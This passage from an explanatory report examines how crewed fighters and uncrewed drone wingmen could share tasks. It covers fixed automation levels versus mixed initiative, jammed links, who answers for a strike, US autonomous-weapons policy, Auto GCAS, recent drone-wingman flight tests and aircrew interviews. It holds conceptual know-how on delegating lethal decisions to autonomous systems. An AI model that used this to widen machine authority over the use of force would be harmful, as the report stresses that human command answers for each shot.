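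Jamming affects the receiver, so a wingman close to the enemy may be able to send messages but not receive them. The pilot could accept the wingman's proposal, while the wingman hears no answer and does something else. Asking for confirmation doesn't help, because whoever sends the last message never knows whether it arrived. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no number of messages solves it over an unreliable link. The team therefore needs a division of work that both sides already know and that doesn't depend on a final message.

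Radio silence is easier to manage because the team chooses it. The pilot and wingman can agree beforehand when it starts and what each will do. They can still listen for an emergency order, although sending one may give away the sender's position.

A profile of levels still works without a link, but it has different effects. On the SEAD mission, with the levels suggested earlier, this would happen:

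| Task | Level | Effect of losing the link |
|---|---|---|
| Supply sensor data | 7 | The wingman keeps searching, but its reports don't arrive |
| Update target data | 4 | The pilot can't accept changes, so the shared list goes out of date |
| Jam | 6 | The wingman starts jamming, and nobody can stop it |
| Strike | 5 | The wingman can't get approval, so it can't fire |
| Assess damage | 3 | The wingman can only store its suggestion for later |

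Losing the link gives the wingman more freedom to jam and none to strike, though nobody has changed a setting. A planner therefore has to decide separately what the wingman may do without a link. For example, it might continue jamming a known radar for up to ten minutes but not start jamming a new one.

### A new missile site behind the jamming

Suppose the F-35 is four minutes from the launcher it will attack, and the wingman is ahead of it, jamming the northern radar. The enemy jams the link. A minute later, the wingman detects a missile site close to the F-35's route. The site wasn't on the target list, and the pilot doesn't know about it.

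Under levels of automation, the outcome depends on how the planner described the jamming task. If the order named only the known radars, the wingman keeps jamming the northern one, and the F-35 flies towards a new site that nobody is jamming. If the order covered any radar that threatens the F-35, the wingman may switch to the new one. But the northern radar can then detect the F-35, and the pilot still thinks the wingman is jamming that radar. In either case, the wingman is not allowed to attack the new site, even if it has a clear shot, because the strike is at level 5.

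Under mixed initiative, the wingman would normally report the site and propose a new division of work. The pilot might accept, turn away, or tell it to stay on the northern radar. Without a link, the wingman can only act or wait. In the earlier example of Horvitz's rule, where the pilot had time to spare, the wingman had to be 83% sure that the pilot wanted the jamming before it acted without asking. When it can't ask, the threshold falls to 75%. A wingman 80% sure now jams the radar instead of asking, while one 60% sure does nothing. Either choice may be sensible, but the pilot can't tell which one the wingman will make.

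A rule agreed before takeoff would make the wingman predictable. If the link fails, the rule could require the wingman to keep jamming the northern radar until 10:09, then fly to a place where the link is likely to work and report what it has found. The pilot could agree not to cross a certain line without a link unless the F-35's own sensors show that the way is clear. The pilot might then have to give up the attack, and the rule wouldn't protect an F-35 that had already crossed the line. But the pilot and the wingman would each know what the other was going to do, and they could negotiate over the new site once the link was back. A mixed-initiative wingman therefore needs a prescribed division of work to fall back on. This conclusion is based on a case worked through on paper rather than a trial.

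### Who answers for a shot

At its highest degree, mixed initiative has no fixed assignments, but people in a chain of command need to know beforehand who may order an attack, and afterwards who ordered it. Suppose one wingman proposes a target, another supplies its position, and the pilot agrees while evading a missile. If the target turns out to be a civilian lorry, it is hard to say who decided to attack it.

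Voshell and colleagues describe a "double-bind" in which a human is responsible for the team's errors but the automation has the authority to act. The officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" was in much the same position. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended officially reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor after launch, which Hawley thought unfair. The Washington Post reported that Central Command planned no punishment.

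In *Artificial Intelligence*, Ichaso (2022), a Spanish Air Force pilot then at a NATO air power centre, suggests that if an aircraft under AI control made a fatal error, the commander who ordered the mission would most likely be responsible. Ichaso also considers the programmer and the aircraft's pilot, who may have had no chance to intervene. A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* places responsibility for the lawful use of AI with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

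Negotiation can also help with accountability. A recorded exchange might show why the pilot approved a shot, what information the wingman had and which uncertainties it reported, while a button press shows only that the pilot approved. Negotiation conflicts with the chain of command when the authority to fire is open to negotiation.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on such weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be in force. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) lists respect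 for the chain of command among the memorandum's aims, so a revision is unlikely to leave the authority to fire open to negotiation.

The 2023 directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* criticises the directive for keeping significant loopholes from the 2012 version.

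The directive does not require a human to approve every shot, as an article in War on the Rocks points out, though people often assume it does. The Pentagon official quoted by NOTUS, for example, claimed that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. Some of these systems need two additional reviews by senior officials, one before the Pentagon starts to acquire them and one before use.

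The requirement that a pilot authorise each attack by a wingman therefore comes from more specific guidance and the rules of engagement, both of which the directive leaves room for. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports that anyone who authorises or operates weapons covered by the directive must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Commanders can make those rules stricter for a particular mission, as the Air Force did for Patriot after the second shootdown.

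Weapon release tends towards a prescribed split of authority. Reviewers judge a weapon long before anyone knows the mission, so they need to know under what conditions it can fire. Commanders write rules of engagement for crews they may not be able to reach later. If a pilot and a wingman could renegotiate who authorises a strike, neither the reviewers nor the commander would know what they had approved.

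The pilot could still authorise a strike before losing the link. If the pilot picks one launcher and gives the wingman five minutes to attack it, a human has selected the target, much as with a guided missile. If the pilot approves an attack on any launcher in the valley, the wingman selects the target, which fits the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The first kind of permission wouldn't cover the new site in the jammed-link case, because nobody knew about it when the pilot gave the order.

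A prescribed division of tasks between humans and machines can still be a bad one, since the crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement. Friendly fire remains a concern, and Senator Gallego's office published a letter asking the Pentagon how the updated directive would prevent autonomous systems from attacking US troops.

### Several pilots and several drones

A formation makes it harder to say who is in charge of a drone. If two F-35s fly with four drone wingmen and any aircraft may negotiate with any other, there are 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 negotiating pairs. If each wingman deals only with its own pilot, and the two pilots deal with each other, there are only five pairs. That means fewer interruptions, but a wingman that could help the other F-35 has to go through both pilots first.

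Voshell and colleagues propose a compromise in a concept developed partly for DARPA. An aircraft can belong to several teams at once, with a different role in each, and teams can form and dissolve as tasks change. Leaders, however, can pass on only the authority they have received. A fighter pilot might be allowed to group drones for an assigned attack, while an officer managing the wider air battle, who has more time to decide, moves drones between pilots. The team can negotiate over tasks, but only within prescribed limits. The paper describes the concept and how to evaluate it, but reports no results.

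Levels of automation also need more detail in a formation. A profile that requires "the pilot" to approve a strike is ambiguous when there are two pilots. It also has to specify who takes over if one F-35 is lost. Under jamming, the drone wingmen can't distinguish a leader that has been shot down from one that has only lost its link. If they switch to the second pilot while the first is still giving orders, both pilots may send a drone against the same launcher, or each may leave it to the other. A cautious planner could let the second pilot take over sensing and jamming after a minute of silence from the first, but require an explicit handover for strikes.

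Ichaso raises a more extreme case, in which some pilots have lost consciousness and software is flying their fighters. Ichaso leaves open whether the AI or a pilot who is still conscious should then take control of the formation. If a human has to authorise each attack, only a conscious pilot can have the authority to fire. The software could still keep the aircraft apart and fly the unconscious pilots home.

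## Which model do combat aircraft in service and on test follow?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 and F-35, which has rescued pilots who lost consciousness, is the clearest in-service example of a prescribed level of automation. The uncrewed wingmen now on test are harder to classify because public accounts describe the pilot's orders but contain almost nothing about how the drone could reply.

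### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Auto GCAS works by predicting a crash. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin, the system relies on GPS and a digital map, scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected positions, and starts a recovery "at the last instant". The prediction also accounts for what the aircraft can do, according to *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article in Defense One. Waiting until then presumably keeps the software from interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose.

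The recovery starts automatically, and the pilot can override it. Aerospace Testing International describes an extra step, in which the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot doesn't respond, the system takes control, steers the aircraft onto a safe path and hands control back.

With that prompt, Auto GCAS works at about level 6 on the 1978 scale, where the computer gives notice and then acts unless the human stops it. By prompting the pilot, the software also starts an exchange without being asked, and the pilot's response determines who pulls the aircraft up. But the designers fixed both outcomes in advance, so the pilot and the software can't negotiate. The pilot can cancel the recovery but can't tell the software that a turn would be safer than a climb.

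A fixed level suits this task because, in terms of Horvitz's rule, the probability that the pilot wants to avoid the ground is close to 1, and doing nothing would lose the aircraft. A wingman deciding whether to jam a radar is seldom as sure what the pilot wants. Collisions with other aircraft are more like collisions with the ground in this respect, and *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that the developers have also built an automatic system for avoiding them and combined it with the ground-avoidance system.

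Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with rescuing 13 pilots in 12 F-16s. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early case in which a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre and the F-16 rolled itself upright.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. That would be about 74% of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98), though the 98% is a developer's estimate. According to Weber, the same kind of crash accounts for only 26% of aircraft losses. Its share of deaths is probably higher because a pilot who has passed out or hasn't noticed the ground doesn't eject.

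A count of saves doesn't measure trust, because the system can rescue an unconscious pilot who never trusted it. How often pilots override it without good reason would be better evidence. The count also doesn't show whether the system makes pilots complacent, as the National Academies fear. Researchers would have to check whether pilots with the system watch their height less carefully. Pilots can override the system, and it returns control within moments, which may help explain how an automatic takeover reached service after the Cognitive Cockpit team had struggled to win support for the idea.

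### What the F-22 pilot could order

In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a single drone, the YFQ-44A prototype of Anduril's FQ-44 Fury. Crewed fighters had flown beside the Air Force's new drone wingmen that summer without controlling them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026).

Earlier tests used other aircraft as stand-ins. The University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024) describes flights with Lockheed Martin in which a human "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet commanded two AI-controlled L-29 jets. Alert 5's *GA-ASI's MQ-20 takes tactical orders from an F-22 pilot* reports that in February 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20, a General Atomics drone.

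| Test | What the human ordered | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Two L-29s, 2024 | Which targets to attack | Flew the two jets as a team against two mock enemy jets, with simulated weapons |
| MQ-20, February 2026 | Manoeuvres, changes of waypoint, combat air patrols (guarding an area of sky) and engaging an airborne threat | Carried out the orders and made some decisions from its own sensor data |
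| YFQ-44A, October 2026 | "High-level tactical directives" | Interpreted the directives and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

In each test, the human set the task during the flight and the software worked out how to do it, much as when a pilot calls a play. The MQ-20's orders also varied in detail. A change of waypoint controls part of the route, while an order to patrol can leave the route to the drone. If the pilot could choose between these orders, the automation was adaptable. It is unclear whether the YFQ-44A's orders varied in this way, because neither Stassis nor D'Urso lists them.

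It is also unclear whether the YFQ-44A could propose anything to the pilot. Both articles describe the pilot sending orders to the drone, but neither mentions the drone sending back questions, warnings or suggestions. The drone may have lacked this ability, or the Air Force may have chosen not to publicise it.

SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots* quotes General Atomics' president as saying that the MQ-20 could use its sensors "to make independent decisions". But a drone can make many decisions without ever asking its pilot anything. Public accounts of these tests fit prescribed delegation, perhaps with the level varying in flight. They don't show mixed initiative, but they give too little detail to rule it out.

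In the L-29 test, the battle manager chose the targets, but the two jets then worked together, so software must have divided some of the work between them. It isn't clear whether the manager could see or change that division. If somebody else was flying the L-39, the test also shows little about what a pilot alone in a fighter could handle.

### Too much data for one pilot

Lieutenant General Cropsey gave the warning about data at a military simulation conference on 1 December 2026. Trevithick quotes the general as saying that a "massive cognitive load" is already overwhelming operators. The Air Force plans to collect data from many sensors and pass it to the person responsible for lethal decisions. Cropsey wants those decisions to be "largely intuitive", and compared the ideal system to a phone, which contains complex electronics but responds to a touch. This is a senior official's judgement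 rather than a test result, but it comes from the office that oversees the service's development and testing.

Cropsey's remedy, turning a mass of data into a few simple choices, could fit either model. It requires a high level of automation for analysing information, and either side could still start the exchange. However, a pilot who sees only the final choice has less basis for questioning it. In the invented exchange about the fourth radar, the pilot could improve the wingman's proposal only because he saw how the jobs fitted together. If the display had hidden those connections, he could only have approved or refused the proposal, as at level 5.

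How the pilot answers also matters, because a wingman's question takes more attention if the pilot has to look down and take a hand off the controls to answer it. The F-22 pilots in the MQ-20 tests used a tablet in the cockpit. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes a release by L3Harris, the manufacturer that supplied communications for the first test, in October 2025. The tablet worked with a computer module that lets engineers add new software to the F-22 more easily. Another TWZ article reports doubts about how well tablets would work in single-seat jets and says that several companies are exploring alternatives.

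The US Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps also want their operators to be able to pass control of drones to one another, according to Trevithick. A pilot who receives another service's drone mid-mission must immediately know what it may do without the pilot's approval. A common set of automation levels would make that easier, even if the pilot and drone then negotiated over the tasks.

### Software that flies the fight

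The X-62A, a modified F-16, has shown how well software can fight without a human at the controls in flights for DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In the programme's earlier AlphaDogfight Trials, an AI agent decisively beat a highly skilled fighter pilot in a simulated dogfight, according to a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center. Breaking Defense reports that the X-62A flew under AI control in 2024 with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall aboard. By 2026, AI systems were routinely flying mock dogfights within visual range, and Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that combat beyond visual range is the next step.

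The Belfer Center paper treats the X-62A's flights as further support for teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The flights do support one precondition for teaming, that a pilot could leave the manoeuvring to a wingman. But in a dogfight, the software controls one aircraft with one clear goal and has no tasks to share out. It could win every time without being able to explain a plan or detect that its pilot is busy. Longer-range combat is closer to the SEAD mission because it depends more on sensor data and on choosing when to shoot, but software could also do that alone.

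In a Swedish test in May 2025, an AI agent and a human pilot shared the work of fighting a mock battle beyond visual range. The manufacturer Saab let the agent, Centaur, from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter against a crewed Gripen D. *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E* (Felstead, 2025) reports that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and cued the pilot to fire. Nordic Defence Sector adds that a safety pilot was ready to take over.

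The agent started an exchange with the pilot by cueing him to fire, the decision over which air forces keep the tightest control. The exchange still fits a prescribed level, because the agent chose the moment and the pilot took the shot, as at level 4, and this division was presumably set before takeoff. The pilot could decline to fire, but neither account describes a way for him to tell the agent to get closer first or attack from another side. If the agent could have used such a reply, the Gripen would be a case of mixed initiative in flight.

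### A planner that takes the pilot's preferences

The German Aerospace Center's cockpit display, whose planner offers the pilot new plans when a threat appears, is much closer to mixed initiative. A companion paper on manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T), *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026), explains how either the planner or the pilot can start the exchange. The planner tracks indicators such as risk and available resources. When an indicator moves outside preset limits, the planner calculates several new plans, and the pilot picks one or adapts it. The pilot can start the same process by adding a no-fly zone.

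German Air Force pilots told the designers that it was especially important to be able to enter new conditions quickly, such as a standing instruction to keep half the drones within a certain distance of the fighter. When they adapted a plan themselves, they wanted to change its priorities, for instance by adjusting the level of risk or putting the allocation of tasks ahead of timing. On the SEAD mission, a pilot might ask for less risk to the wingman, and the planner might then give the northern radar to the F-35 without the pilot having to assign the task directly.

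The display sums up each plan in three bars and a set of icons. In one example from Ernst and colleagues, the current plan has an expected success rate of 40%, based on 60% compliance with the mission's objectives and a risk level of 80%. Grey icons need no attention, while a red one marks a serious problem, such as danger to the drones. The display has the kind of simplicity Cropsey asked for, and the pilot can still see the reasons by clicking on an icon. But Ernst and colleagues don't give a formula for the overall figure, and a pilot could easily mistake 40% for a more exact forecast than anyone can make about an enemy.

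Choosing between plans matters most when neither is clearly better, such as when one is more likely to achieve the tasks but would lose more drones. The planner can calculate both outcomes, but how many drones a target is worth depends on the commander's priorities, so the pilot chooses.

The design is mixed-initiative for the drones' tasks because the pilot can also start an exchange. Whoever sets the limits on the indicators still has a lot of influence, since narrow limits would make the planner interrupt often and wide ones might keep it from alerting the pilot until a plan had nearly failed.

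Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues want to extend the idea up the chain of command. Their example mission has two fighters with four drones each, a helicopter, a drone swarm managed by a ground station, and an overall commander. Each would have its own planning software. If one fighter's plan changed, its software would send requests or new constraints to the levels above, which might then change their own plans. At present, crews can switch during a mission only to plans prepared before it began. The new arrangement would be more flexible, but it would need working communication links, and the paper leaves jammed conditions to further research.

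At a first workshop, the pilots who saw a mock-up of the display liked the layout and understood the bars and icons. They found the risk information too detailed and wanted to see the drones' tasks on a map instead of in a text schedule. The designers plan to test the display in a flight simulator, which would show whether pilots can use it while flying.

### What aircrew want from the next fighter

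Weigand and Embacher, who both worked for the German defence company ESG, interviewed eight pilots and four weapon systems officers for *The Next Generation Cockpit*. The interviews were about the fighter that Europe's Future Combat Air System programme is meant to produce. They could analyse only eleven of the twelve interviews because one consent form was missing.

The aircrew wanted to manage drones without steering each one. They worried that a pilot alone in the cockpit would be "busy making micro adjustments" instead of making decisions. They insisted on making critical decisions themselves, and they all wanted to be able to override automation that adapts during flight. They also wanted to know what the automation was doing and why, so that they wouldn't lose situation awareness.

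The aircrew said that a human must be in the loop, or at least on it, when weapons are fired. In the usual military sense, a human in the loop approves each attack, while a human on the loop watches and can stop it. These roles correspond to levels 5 and 6 on the 1978 scale. The aircrew's minimum is therefore looser than the current American requirement that a pilot authorise every attack by a wingman.

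The aircrew accepted that automation might change with the phase of flight, an emergency or their workload. But almost all objected to using physiological measurements to trigger these changes, and one thought that monitoring the pilot and changing the display in response might be "even more dangerous". This is a problem for designs like the Cognitive Cockpit, which relied partly on such measurements. The program in the US Army experiment, which relied only on the tasks under way, would be closer to what the aircrew wanted.

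The interviews also produced a requirement that software that takes the initiative should have a way of dealing with repeated refusals. For example, a wingman whose proposal to jam a radar has been refused three times might wait until something changes before proposing it again. The scheduling program LookOut withdrew when its user ignored it, but that doesn't cover a machine that keeps repeating a refused proposal.

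Aircrew generally preferred physical buttons, which they can find by feel and which give feedback when pressed. They expected touchscreens to be hard to use with gloves or during violent manoeuvres, which adds to the doubts about tablets. Some liked that voice commands would let them keep their eyes outside the cockpit, but others thought speech recognition would be too unreliable, particularly under high g-forces.

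Opinions about trust also differed. Some expected to trust a system once it had proved reliable, while others said trust was irrelevant because their lives would depend on the system either way. These views concern an aircraft that nobody has flown, and they don't show how the same people would behave with a drone beside them.

### What a wingman has to know about its pilot

An uncrewed wingman could save its pilot some of these exchanges if it understood what the pilot was trying to do. To find out what it would have to know, Swedish researchers reviewed earlier models of drone operations and interviewed four experienced fighter pilots, a drone operator and two specialists in uncrewed aircraft. Each interviewee played a fighter pilot on a reconnaissance mission set around 2040 and sketched the events on paper. In the scenario, a ground operator was due to hand over a wingman to the pilot,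 and the link to the wingman later failed without warning.

The interviewees largely agreed about the handover. They would follow the flight plans and a standard procedure, check the wingman's identity and condition, and refuse control if something more urgent came up. When the link failed, they would first try to restore it. If that didn't work, they split three ways:

- Three of the pilots and the drone operator would continue the mission as long as the wingman kept to its search plan, which they would check by radar.
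- The two specialists would abort and have the wingman land or crash in a designated area, to protect people on the ground.
- The fourth pilot would abort and might destroy the wingman, to protect the information it carried.

All seven people had the same mission and broadly the same goals, which were to complete the task, fly safely and keep the enemy from gaining an advantage. They disagreed about which goal mattered most once the link was lost. A wingman that had learned the most common response would have misjudged three of them, and without a link it couldn't have asked. Seven people are too few to show how common each view is among pilots, and the researchers diagrammed intent but didn't build software to infer it. They recommend that a wingman start from the plans and fallback procedures the team has already agreed on, and compare what it sees with those.
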